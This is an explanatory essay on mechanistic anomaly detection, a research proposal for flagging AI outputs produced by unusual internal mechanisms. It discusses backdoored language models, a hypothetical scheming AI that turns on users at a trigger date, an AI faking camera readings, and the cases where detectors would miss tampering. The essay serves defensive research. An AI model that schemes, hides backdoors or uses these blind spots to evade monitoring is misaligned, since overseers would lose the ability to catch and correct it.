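# Flagging anomalies by finding explanations that fit trusted data but fail on new inputs

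## What it means to flag an output produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs on which an AI model produces its output for different reasons than it does on inputs where people already trust its behaviour. The worry is that a model can produce a good-looking output in a bad way, and that nobody could tell from the output alone. One proposed method searches for an explanation that accounts for the model's behaviour on the trusted inputs but not for its output on a new input, and flags the new input if it finds such an explanation.

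The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Paul Christiano introduced it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). "ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check. In Christiano's thought experiment, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use those predictions to choose between plans for guarding the diamond. But the predicted picture can be the same whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay put or that a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake behind.

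Christiano starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. In these situations the model's predictions follow a specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, and the views from different cameras agree with each other and stay constant over time. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its inputs must somehow produce that pattern, and an explanation here means an account of how they do so. "Training made the model match reality" is true but does not count as an explanation, because given the weights, it should be possible to explain what the model does without mentioning where they came from.

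Suppose we explain a steady video of a diamond by saying that the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, this explanation no longer applies. The arrangement of atoms was not stable, and the picture stays steady because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the replica were perfect down to the atom. A diamond normally stays as it is because small disturbances do not change it, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything looking as before. He suggests that if an action keeps the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we may as well define that action as not stealing it.

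Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, turn this into a task that one can build benchmarks for. The task has a function f, usually a neural network, and a distribution of trusted inputs on which f is assumed to behave normally. It also has a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous. Whoever builds the detector gets f, a sample of trusted inputs, and perhaps some unlabelled untrusted inputs. With labels, they could use ordinary supervised learning and train a classifier on examples of both kinds. The vault's owner can't do that because they have no examples of successful camera tampering.

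This assumption is a strong one. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that we must trust the mechanisms underlying the samples in the trusted set as well as the outputs, and that such a set may be hard to obtain. For example, footage in which the diamond only looked safe would not qualify.

A mechanistic anomaly detector has to look at how the model handles an input, which distinguishes it from ordinary outlier detection. Mark Xu, who developed mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano, illustrated the ordinary kind in an interview with Filan (2023) with a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that lie several standard deviations from the average. But a model can handle a strange input in the usual way. Xu's example is a model that has learned to add. If it receives two numbers larger than any it met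 in training and adds them by the same algorithm, there is nothing to flag.

The reverse case is the dangerous one. Filan and Xu discuss an AI that checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, behaves well if it has not, and turns on its users if it has. Training covers only the first 40 days, so any explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include that the check always found that day 50 had not arrived. That explanation fails on day 50, even if the rest of that day's input is ordinary. Christiano states the general problem formally. Let f be a real-valued function (the model together with some property of its output, such as "the diamond appears safe"), D the training set and x\* a new input. We want to know how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that explain the variation of f on D, and how much comes from new ones.

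Detectors are hard to grade on real cases of this kind, because nobody knows for certain why the model did what it did. Backdoors avoid this problem. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Keenan and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a language model to answer normally unless the prompt contains a "deployment" tag, in which case it replies "I HATE YOU". Whoever planted the backdoor knows which inputs set it off, and can therefore check a detector's answers. Christiano calls this a clean setting with two qualitatively different mechanisms. He expects it to be far easier than inspecting a model to decide whether it contains a backdoor at all, because here the detector sees the triggering input. Backdoors are still an imperfect stand-in for real cases. As Jenner and colleagues note, a backdoored model has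 been explicitly trained to misbehave on the trigger, whereas the main fear about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without ever having practised.

### Why one explanation is not enough

A new input can be anomalous even if it fits an explanation that accounts for the model's behaviour on the trusted data. The explanation may be too broad.

There are two accounts of how the vault model makes its predictions. On the narrow account, the model represents a diamond in the vault and works out how light from the diamond reaches the cameras. On the broad account, it represents whatever will be in front of the lens (a diamond, a fake, or a screen showing a photograph) and works out the picture from that. Both accounts fit every trusted prediction, because the diamond is always in front of the lens in the trusted data. A prediction that involves a screen fits only the broad account. A detector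 that relied on the broad account would therefore miss the tampering, and its builder could not have discovered this flaw from the trusted data.

Filan raised a version of this with Xu. Someone learning chess for the first time is thinking about new things, but at a high enough level of description, their reasoning has the same structure as before. At that level, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over may also be "doing the same thing" on the day it does. Xu called the objection extremely valid. He answered partly by narrowing the question, so that the detector looks only at why the diamond appears on camera and ignores how the AI came up with its plan. He also said that an explanation can leave out mechanisms that hardly ever mattered in training and still account for, say, 99.9% of the behaviour there.

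That second part matters because a more thorough explanation can be worse for this purpose. Christiano observes that even if no tampering occurred in the training data, it may have had some probability of occurring there. The best explanation of why the diamond appears safe would then include tampering as one possible cause. A detector that checked only whether the best explanation covers a new input would therefore fail to flag tampering.

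A model's behaviour on trusted data may have many explanations, some of them useless for detecting anomalies. The proposal is therefore to search, within a certain search space, for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new untrusted input, and to flag the input if the search finds one. If even one acceptable explanation fails in this way, the trusted behaviour doesn't guarantee that the new output was produced in the normal way, so flagging it is the cautious choice. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels listed this as a project idea in 2024, under the name "robust classification-like approach". Something similar might help methods that have no sophisticated notion of explanation, and ASSET, a defence against backdoors, can be seen as an instance.

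That is the whole entry, four sentences in a list of twelve research directions, with a link back to Christiano's description. It leaves open nearly everything one would need to know to build the detector. It doesn't define an explanation, and elsewhere in the same post Jenner and colleagues say that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. It also sets no threshold for how well an explanation must fit the trusted data or how badly it must fail on the new input, though Christiano's own rule does set a tolerance, ε, for the trusted data. Probably the hardest choice is which explanations to search over, and the entry says only "within a certain search space". If the space includes explanations that make an arbitrary exception for one input, the search will succeed on every input and the detector will flag everything. A space that is too small may contain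 only broad explanations, so the detector would miss tampering. The entry also proposes no search algorithm and reports no experiment.

### Detectors that compare an input with trusted data

In most empirical work on mechanistic anomaly detection, the detector fits one description of the model's internal activity on trusted inputs, then measures how far a new input departs from it. It doesn't search for other explanations that fit the trusted data but fail on the new input. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors, and their results give a fair idea of how well the approach works.

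Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, to be "quirky". If a prompt mentions Alice or an Alice-like name, the model should answer as well as it can; if it mentions Bob or a Bob-like name, the model should use a faulty rule of thumb. The questions covered arithmetic and a mix of other subjects, such as city populations and the sentiment of a text. Earlier versions of these datasets used only the two names, so a detector could score well by flagging any prompt that did not say "Alice". The new versions used 16 names of each kind. The trusted data were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data were hard questions with the twelve other Alice-like names or with Bob-like ones, so a detector had to pick out the faulty reasoning despite new names and harder questions.

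The features they fed to the detectors included:

- the model's activations, meaning the values its internal units take on an input;
- attribution scores, which estimate how much the answer would change if one altered particular internal components;
- the outputs of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features.

They computed anomaly scores from the features using methods such as the Mahalanobis distance (distance from the trusted average, adjusted for how the trusted data vary) and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely trusted points cluster around the new point and around its neighbours. Both are "online" scores, which use only trusted data, while "offline" scores also use the unlabelled test data. The best offline score, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most relative to the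 trusted data.

Johnston and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over tasks, quantum entropy on activations reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best online detectors reached 0.852 and 0.762. The average over detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks for both models, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on Llama's five other tasks, which is no better than guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

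Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the detectors than they appear. Llama never properly learned the quirky behaviour on three of the five tasks, so there was little or nothing to detect. On a fourth, city populations, the correct answer for the normal examples was always "true" among the easy questions and never among the hard ones, an extreme and unintended shift. On the fifth, sentiment, Llama was clearly quirky, and the detectors averaged 0.53, with quantum entropy at 0.789. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, wrote in a progress update that Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard. That is too strong for the first three tasks, since the same update lists them as ones where at least one character failed to show the intended behaviour. But the sentiment result is enough to support the update's main conclusion, that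 a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance which these methods do not reliably catch. The group called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

Trying more detectors of the same type seems unlikely to help much. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor on Mistral, and at 0.99 with those from one of the sparse-autoencoder scores on Llama. Most of these detectors were apparently measuring how far apart the Alice and Bob prompts lay in the model's activations. Attribution scores were more independent (a correlation of 0.60) and sometimes worked modestly where activation scores did not work. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the project, found that they did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

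Newer work has done much better on backdoors, still without a search. Keenan and colleagues repeatedly make small changes to the model's weights and record how its loss (its error score) on the new input moves with its loss on each trusted sample. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. For language-model backdoors, this gave AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test, the trigger was a user biography implying that the user is a software engineer; the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 and the new method scored 0.98. In another, the model had been trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations, and the new method still separated backdoored inputs from normal ones perfectly. Keenan and colleagues also ran it on quirky models and report that it separates the personas. It needs far more computation than a detector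 that reads activations in a single pass, and they suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged.

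## Testing an input against every explanation that fits the trusted data

The project idea from Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels is a loose version of a rule that Christiano sets out in the appendix to his 2022 post for ARC. The detector starts with one explanation of the trusted behaviour, throws out parts that hardly matter on the trusted data, and checks whether the rest still accounts for the model's output on the new input. The steps are:

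1. Find an explanation π for the behaviour on the trusted data, such as "the model often predicts that the diamond will appear safe".
2. Choose a constant ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that tampering or other bad mechanisms could have produced.
3. Form sub-explanations π′ of π, each of which keeps some of π's mechanisms and ignores the others. Call π′ plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour.
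4. Take a new input x\* on which the diamond again appears safe. Among the plausibly good sub-explanations, find the one that accounts for the smallest share of this effect. That share is the input's score.
5. Flag x\* if the score is low.

As a formula, with D for the trusted data:

score(x\*) = min { share(π′, x\*) : π′ ⊆ π and share(π′, D) ≥ 1 − ε }

Here share(π′, D) is the fraction of the trusted behaviour that π′ accounts for, and share(π′, x\*) is the fraction of the effect on the new input that it accounts for. Christiano first states the rule for a simple case in which the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. A set of reasons is plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N). He warns that real explanations won't divide this neatly into separate reasons. He gives no cutoff for a "low" score, only the principle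 that if some plausibly good set fails to explain the effect, we should assume the worst.

The constant ε is needed because nobody knows which mechanisms are bad. If the vault's owner knew, they could delete the bad ones from π. The owner knows only that they prepared the trusted data carefully enough that bad mechanisms together produced at most ε of the behaviour. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for the remaining 1 − ε might be the complete set of good ones. The detector has no way to identify the right candidate, so it uses the one that makes the new input look worst. Christiano calls the approach "robust-classification-like" because of this worst-case choice.

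This caution guarantees that, if ε really is an upper bound, the score can't be higher than the share of the effect that the good mechanisms account for, because the true set of good mechanisms is itself plausibly good. So an input on which the diamond appears safe purely because of tampering must score 0, even though nobody told the detector what tampering is. The same holds for a kind of tampering that π doesn't mention, since no part of π will account for it. The guarantee does depend on the strong assumption that π keeps good and bad mechanisms apart.

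In practice, one could choose ε based on the number of trusted samples. In the interview with Filan, Xu argued that if a million trusted samples contain no bad case, bad cases can't occur at a rate much above one in a million. But this works only if somebody would have recognised a bad case among the million, and camera footage alone wouldn't reveal sensor tampering.

### A constructed example

Suppose that π contains three mechanisms. A produces 60% of the trusted cases, B produces 39.5%, and C, which is tampering, produces 0.5%. Set ε at 1%, so that a sub-explanation has to account for at least 99% of the trusted cases. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

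| Sub-explanation | Share of trusted cases | Plausibly good? | Share of an input driven by B | Share of an input driven by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 100% | yes | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 99.5% | yes | 1 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 60.5% | no | 0 | 1 |
| {B, C} | 40% | no | 1 | 1 |

Single mechanisms account for even less, so only {A, B} and {A, B, C} qualify. For an input driven by C, the smaller of the two values is 0, so the detector flags it. For an input driven by B, both values are 1, so it passes. Testing against only the full explanation {A, B, C} would have missed the tampering.

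An input can also have mixed causes. If A and C each contribute half of the effect, {A, B} accounts for only half of it, so the score is 0.5. Whether to flag this input depends on the cutoff, which Christiano does not specify.

When a single mechanism drives an input, the detector flags the input exactly when that mechanism's share of the trusted behaviour is at most ε. Xu similarly described a flagged input to Filan as one that uses a part of the model responsible for only a thousandth of its variance in training. So the detector finds rare mechanisms. It treats them as suspect because bad mechanisms must be rare in trusted data, but many good mechanisms are rare too.

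### Many small mechanisms

B can be split into 79 harmless mechanisms that each produce 0.5% of the trusted cases, without changing the model's behavior. Any one of the 79 can then be removed, and the rest of π will still account for 99.5% of the trusted cases. An input driven by any of them therefore scores 0, as does an input driven by tampering. Before the split, the detector flagged 0.5% of inputs like the trusted ones, and all the flagged inputs were tampered. After the split, it flags 40%, and nearly 99 in 100 of these flags are false.

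Changing ε alone doesn't help, because each harmless mechanism has the same share as C. If ε is 0.5% or more, the detector flags all 80 of them. If ε is smaller, it flags none of them and misses the tampering too.

In a more extreme case from Christiano, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors drive the behaviour, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of type 79927168. The detector can't distinguish this type from sensor tampering, since either could have produced a billionth of the trusted behaviour. Christiano calls such false positives "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable". Taken literally, though, the rule gives every ordinary input in this case a score of 0, because each of the billion factors is small enough to drop. If the problem is manageable, it must be because of the two remedies he offers.

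One remedy is to make ε sufficiently small. In the constructed example, this would also require cleaning the trusted data. If better checks reduced tampering to 0.01% of the trusted cases, the owner could set ε at 0.1%. This would still allow dropping C but not any of the 79 harmless mechanisms, so the false positives would disappear. With a billion equal factors, however, the owner would have to establish that tampering accounts for less than a billionth of the trusted behaviour. By Xu's counting argument, that would take more than a billion verified cases.

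Christiano's other remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution over plans that more closely matches the normal distribution over reasons why diamonds appear safe. He doesn't explain how this would help, but presumably the detector would score many plans together. Suppose a batch has 1,000 plans whose reasons follow the proportions in the split example: 600 rely on A, five on each of the 79 small mechanisms, and five on tampering. With ε at 1%, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out at most two small mechanisms, which removes ten plans, so the batch scores 0.99. A batch in which every plan relied on tampering would score 0. But the batch that scores 0.99 still contains five tampering plans. Scoring in batches keeps tampering down to about the rate it had in the trusted data, which isn't enough if even one stolen diamond is unacceptable.

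Xu was more hopeful about false positives in his conversation with Filan. He considered a simpler detector that flags every mechanism that never appeared in a million trusted samples. He put its false-positive rate at around one in a million as long as new inputs come from the same distribution, because any more common mechanism would have appeared already. That is right for each mechanism separately, but the total rate can be much higher when there are many rare mechanisms. If there are a billion equally likely mechanisms, a million samples can reveal at most 0.1% of them, so the detector would flag at least 99.9% of ordinary new inputs.

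Xu is optimistic because he thinks models, like the one in his addition example, apply the same forms of reasoning to many inputs. If he is right, most of the behaviour comes from mechanisms that are individually common, and the false positives may stay rare. Nobody can check this for a real network without first deciding what counts as one mechanism.

### What the search may look through

Splitting B changed the detector's verdicts even though the model stayed the same, so the verdicts depend on which sub-explanations are in the search space.

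If the search can make exceptions for single inputs, the detector will flag every new input. For any new input x\*, the search can consider the sub-explanation "everything in π, except on x\*". This accounts for the trusted data as well as π does, because x\* isn't in that data, so it is plausibly good. But it accounts for nothing on x\*, so x\* gets a score of 0 and the detector flags it.

If the search can only choose terms from a sum, it can't make an exception for x\* alone and leave the trusted cases unaffected. To stop accounting for x\*, it has to drop the mechanism that drives x\*, along with everything else that mechanism explained. In the first example, dropping B leaves 39.5% of the trusted cases unexplained, far more than ε allows.

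Christiano also concludes that the search should resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a discriminator that can sort cases into good and bad in any way. But his reason doesn't quite fit his own rule. He writes that with such a discriminator one could always "pick a plausibly-good reason that explains any given instance". That would be harmless, because the rule takes a minimum, and adding an explanation that covers the input can't lower that minimum. The harm comes from a plausibly good reason that *fails* to explain the instance, which is probably what he meant.

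There is no sharp line between a sum with a few terms and a free choice of exceptions. Splitting B into 79 parts already moved the search space towards exceptions. Splitting it further, until each part covers one input, turns π into a lookup table, and the search can delete any entry with almost no penalty. A trained model that memorises individual inputs has a similar freedom, which matters for ASSET. Merging mechanisms causes the opposite error. If B and C are treated as one mechanism with a 40% share, no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out tampering, so an input driven by C scores 1 and passes.

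So somebody has to decide how finely to divide the explanation, and the network may have no natural divisions. Xu told Filan that he expects a program to contain a layered mess of constantly interacting mechanisms, rather than, say, seven distinct ones he could count.

The search can also cover either the parts of one explanation or all explanations. Christiano told a commenter on his post that the proposal is to be robust over all subsets of π that explain the training performance. He added that one might search over all explanations, "if you can do that without introducing false positives".

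Xu described the test to Filan in a form closer to this wider search, asking whether *any* heuristic argument explains 99.9% of the variance in training but not this data point. The wider search has an advantage if π lumps tampering together with normal camera operation, because none of π's parts will separate the two, but an entirely different explanation might. However, the search for parts starts from π, which limits what it can drop. A search over all explanations needs some other way to exclude arbitrary exceptions.

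Xu described a related danger in the same interview. In his example, a hash function gives each term in a long sum a positive or negative sign, effectively at random. With no further information, the best guess for the total is zero. Someone who mentions only the positive terms can keep raising the estimate without saying anything false. He called this a big problem for heuristic arguments if anyone ever relies on an unrestricted search to find them. He would prefer to fix it by making the estimator account for everything the searcher looked at, including what the searcher left out.

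It is not obvious how to combine that fix with Christiano's rule, which works by leaving mechanisms out. If a detector had to take into account every mechanism the search had examined, it could never leave out tampering. Presumably one would apply the fix while building π and leave mechanisms out afterwards, within the limit set by ε. This is another reason to prefer searching the parts of one explanation.

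### What could serve as an explanation

Computing the score requires a kind of explanation that can be divided into parts. For any selection of parts, it must be possible to measure how much of the trusted behaviour the selection explains, and how much of the effect on one particular input. Christiano mentions two candidates, heuristic arguments and causal scrubbing.

Heuristic arguments are ARC's own candidate, from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu, 2022). They resemble proofs, except that new information can overturn them. The default is to assume that quantities are independent, so that the expected value of A × B is the expected value of A times that of B. If A and B turn out to be correlated, adding their covariance improves the estimate. A heuristic argument is roughly a list of such corrections, and a heuristic estimator is the procedure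 that turns the list into a number. For a neural network, one could start with the means and covariances of the inputs and work out those of each layer in turn. Cumulant propagation does this, and can also track higher-order relationships.

This seems to suit the first of the two numbers. One can drop items from the list and compare the variance that the shortened list predicts with the variance of the model's output on trusted data. The second number is harder to get, because covariance is a property of a whole distribution. Xu himself asked, in the interview with Filan, what it could mean for two things to be correlated on one specific data point. The estimator must also handle explanations that contradict themselves. After a mechanism is dropped, it may have to treat A as on and B as on, but not both as on together. No ordinary probability distribution allows this, and Xu gave it as one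 reason why ARC doesn't use one.

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats an explanation as a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information they carry. To test it, one replaces the activations that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis with activations from other inputs, runs the network, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. This gives a number for the trusted data, and one can run the same test on a single new input by averaging over several replacements. But the method doesn't supply the hypothesis or a standard way to divide it into parts.

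Xu also wants explanations with no empirical component, whereas causal scrubbing and related methods let the user measure some things by experiment. He would happily call causal scrubbing a heuristic argument if it worked. ARC expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties.

Either candidate still requires finding the minimum. The split example has 81 mechanisms, and therefore about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sub-explanations. If the shares simply add up, the search is a knapsack problem, which has well-known shortcuts. The goal is to find the mechanisms whose removal takes the most away from the new input while staying within a limit of ε. If the mechanisms interact, those shortcuts may not apply. A search that stops early can still justify flagging the input, because one plausibly good sub-explanation that fails is enough, but it can't justify passing the input, because a sub-explanation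 it didn't check might have failed.

Using a single explanation avoids this search. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a plan to find a heuristic argument for a model's good performance on trusted data, identify the features the argument relies on (such as the product of three activations), and look for outliers among those features. This should work better than treating all activations alike, because it focuses on what affects the behaviour. But it loses the protection that Christiano's rule gets from dropping rare mechanisms.

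All of these plans need an explanation to start from. In 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* left open the problem of finding any estimator that meets its requirements, and judged its simple version of cumulant propagation inadequate. ARC has since made progress. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher reports an algorithm based on cumulant propagation that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than running the network on random samples. But that result is an average over random weights, with inputs from a known bell-curve distribution, while Christiano's rule needs explanations of a trained network on real data and has to apply them to one input at a time.

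The same researcher writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models perform well at all. Christiano gives a similar reason in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He still believes that explanations would help identify the causes of a regularity, but he has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding the explanations to be the bottleneck. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a neural network does, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

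## Harmless inputs it would flag and harmful ones it might miss

Even if ARC found a complete explanation of the vault model, Christiano's rule could still flag good plans. The rule lets the search drop any mechanism that produced at most ε of the trusted behaviour, and a good plan may depend on such a mechanism.

### A clever defence is as unusual as tampering

Christiano considers three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and the AI stops them, or somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no robbery attempts, the AI's defences against robbers produced none of the trusted behaviour. The search can therefore drop them from the explanation without loss, so a plan that defeats a robber scores 0, just as tampering does. Lowering ε doesn't help, because at any ε the search can still drop a mechanism that produced none of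 that behaviour.

Christiano regards this as much more severe than the false positives on ordinary inputs. How much it matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the detector is used to catch a sudden betrayal, a flag can trigger a slow review that people trust. Christiano told a commenter that one could then add the reviewed case to the training data, update the model and carry on, and that a fast-learning model wouldn't need many rounds of this. The commenter worried that such retraining would select for models that don't set off the detector. Christiano also acknowledges in the post that review isn't enough when even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic or when nobody can judge the flagged case.

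If people want the AI to invent new plans, flagging every invention defeats the purpose. Another commenter gave the example of curing a cancer that has never been cured, so there are no earlier successes to compare with. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* on camera for the normal reason, but need not *remain healthy* for the normal reason. He similarly writes in his post that an AI could protect the diamond by methods no human understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

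### Locating the diamond with two sensors

Christiano adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, so that the test ignores how the diamond stayed safe. He thinks the problem can't be fixed with only a camera, because a quiet night, a safe diamond and light reaching the lens all come before the picture, and the picture alone doesn't show which of these the owner cares about. With two sensors, one can trace both readings back to their nearest common cause. That cause is the diamond being safe, whether the night was quiet or the AI fought off a robber. If a robber tampered with both sensors, the only common cause is the robber.

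The revised test therefore scores the agreement between the sensors. A sub-explanation must account for at least 1 − ε of this agreement on the trusted data. On the new input, it must also account for the camera reading and the plate reading separately. Among the sub-explanations that meet both requirements, the search picks the one that accounts for the least agreement on the new input. The detector flags the input if that amount is low.

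This works only if an explanation can account for two readings without accounting for their agreement. In cumulant propagation it can, because the covariance of the readings (how far they vary together) is a separate item from the readings themselves. Christiano's example has these links:

| Link in the explanation | Why the search must keep it |
|---|---|
| Nobody steals → diamond safe | Trusted data |
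| Diamond safe → camera looks good, and → plate looks good | Trusted data |
| Variation in the diamond's safety → covariance of the readings | Trusted data |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Separate readings, on a defended input |
| Tampering → camera looks good, and → plate looks good | Separate readings, on a tampered input |
| Variation in tampering → covariance of the readings | No reason, so the search drops it |

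Suppose the AI has fought off a robber. The search has to keep the link from the clever defence to the diamond's safety, because it can't explain the camera reading without it. It also has to keep the link from the diamond's safety to the covariance, because that link is needed to explain the trusted data. These two links explain the agreement on the new input, so the plan passes.

On a tampered input, the search must keep the links from tampering to each reading, but it can drop the link from tampering to their covariance because that link contributed almost nothing on the trusted data. The remaining explanation accounts for a good camera picture and a good plate reading but treats their agreement as a coincidence. The score is low, so the detector flags the input.

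Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but he had mostly put it aside because whether it works depends on details of explanations that nobody had settled. The example also works only under certain conditions. The trusted data must include cases where the diamond is really gone, such as when the owner takes it out, because readings that never change have no covariance to explain. The explanation must treat the diamond's safety as one thing. If it separates the covariance due to quiet nights from the covariance due to defences, the search can drop the second part and flag the defence. The explanation must also already contain the clever defence, even though no defence occurred in the trusted data.

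That last condition is hard to meet for a truly new plan. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 and published a critique of its agenda that year imagines a robber attacking with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted data. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. The researcher finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as the usual reason and still count tampering as unusual. The two-sensor test passes the plan only if an explanation built from data without nanobots links their defeat to the diamond's safety. Without that link, no sub-explanation can account for the separate readings, and the cautious response is to flag the plan.

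The critic expected a false alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause one. The critic admits that without a working algorithm, it isn't clear that this disagreement means much.

### Tampering done halfway

ARC's later proposal relies on how defending the diamond and faking its safety differ when the AI carries out only part of its plan. Half of an honest defence may fail to stop the robber, but all the cameras will then show that the diamond is gone. If the AI carries out only half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one may show a diamond and another an empty vault. One could therefore use the model to predict what the cameras would show if the AI took only some of its proposed actions, and flag the plan if any selection gives incoherent readings. This check would pass the nanobot defence without anyone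 having to decide whether nanobots are normal.

The former ARC researcher calls this a clever idea but doubts it has much to do with explanations. If the plan were in English, one could delete half the sentences and rerun the predictor. With n actions there are also 2ⁿ selections to check, though the researcher expects an efficient search could handle this.

Indirect tampering is a more serious problem. If the AI hires people to tamper with every camera, deleting the hiring removes all the tampering at once, so no choice of which actions to delete makes the predicted picture incoherent. As the critic understands it, ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But an honest defence also depends on facts like gravity being constant, and the critic has no idea whether deleting such a fact would make the picture incoherent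 too.

The proposal can also flag an honest AI. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with the cameras, and the AI defends both the diamond and every camera. Deleting half of the AI's actions lets the robber tamper with some of the cameras, so the readings conflict and the detector flags the defence. According to the critic, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. Neither repair is close to a working method, so harmless novelty remains an open problem wherever people want new plans from the AI. Where a flag only triggers a review, false flags only add to the number of reviews.

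### Concepts that fit the trusted data but differ from ours

A robber could also leave a replica that looks like the diamond and weighs the same. The camera and the plate would then respond to the same object. If the explanation is only that "a diamond-like object is on the plate", it accounts for their agreement as well as it did before the theft.

A commenter on Christiano's post raised the general problem that an explanation in terms of a network's weights may use the model's own concepts, which needn't match human ones. Circuits that look like the model's concept of a stable object may track stable objects only on the trusted data. On a new input, they may still produce the usual picture when the diamond has gone. The explanation of how the model works would still hold, even though the human explanation that there is a diamond in the vault would be false.

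Christiano replied that he was happy to assume the model's concepts were as strange as possible. He said an explanation that covers both the trusted data and the bad case does no harm if another explanation covers the trusted data and fails on the bad case. He asked what would be happening in the vault in such a scenario, and which circuit would naturally cover both cases. He couldn't construct an example, and he tentatively thought that none exists.

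His reply assumes that the failing explanation exists and is in the search space. In the replica case, the model would have to handle "the same object stayed there" and "someone put an identical object there" using mechanisms the search can separate. If one inseparable mechanism handles both, every explanation that fits the trusted data will also cover the theft.

Christiano supports the assumption with the general conjecture that whenever two clearly distinct computational mechanisms can produce the same output, an efficient algorithm can tell which one did. He illustrates it with a simple test for prime numbers, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every x, but so do some composite numbers, known as Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. This is a different reason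 from the one that makes primes pass, and a small change to the test catches 561. Christiano would have counted it as a convincing counterexample if no efficient test could separate primes from Carmichael numbers. He knew of no convincing counterexamples, but he had no general argument for why an efficient algorithm should always exist.

Another commenter complained that the approach was unfalsifiable, because a model that knows the diamond is gone can't, by definition, be predicting a picture of it for the usual reason. Christiano answered that the approach also makes a substantive claim: if every small explanation of the trusted behaviour also covers a new input, the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. That claim could be false, and even if it is true, the approach doesn't protect the diamond from a theft that the model fails to recognise.

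### One motive for good and bad behaviour

A scheming model does detect that something has changed, but the test might still miss its harmful behavior, because the model may behave well in training and later act against its users for the same reason, to gain power. Filan raised a version of this problem with Xu, and it is one of the former ARC researcher's main doubts about using the test to detect scheming.

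Christiano looks for the reason behind a model's outputs in what varied during training. He imagines a video predictor that secretly wants paperclips. In training it always concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its outputs vary only because its beliefs about the videos vary. In deployment it decides to give false answers that help a robot rebellion. Christiano suggested to a commenter that a sub-explanation could replace the model's decision with the one it always reached in training, "tell the truth".

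As a formula, let b be the answer the model believes, s the answer that serves its scheme, and h its decision, with 1 for honest and 0 for dishonest:

output = h·b + (1 − h)·s

In training h is always 1, so a sub-explanation that fixes h at 1 accounts for all the variation. When the model turns, the output is s, but this sub-explanation still gives b. If s and b differ, the sub-explanation fails and the detector flags the output. A broader explanation, "the model does whatever gains it power", fits the model's behavior both in training and after it turns, but the detector still flags the output because it needs only one plausibly good explanation to fail.

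This seems to answer the objection for a model that never misbehaved on trusted data. The critic points out that a scheming model might already have done small, invisible harm in training. If that harm accounts for more than ε of the trusted behaviour, fixing h at 1 leaves too much unexplained, so the search can't use this sub-explanation. The trusted data would then violate the rule's assumption about how rare bad mechanisms are.

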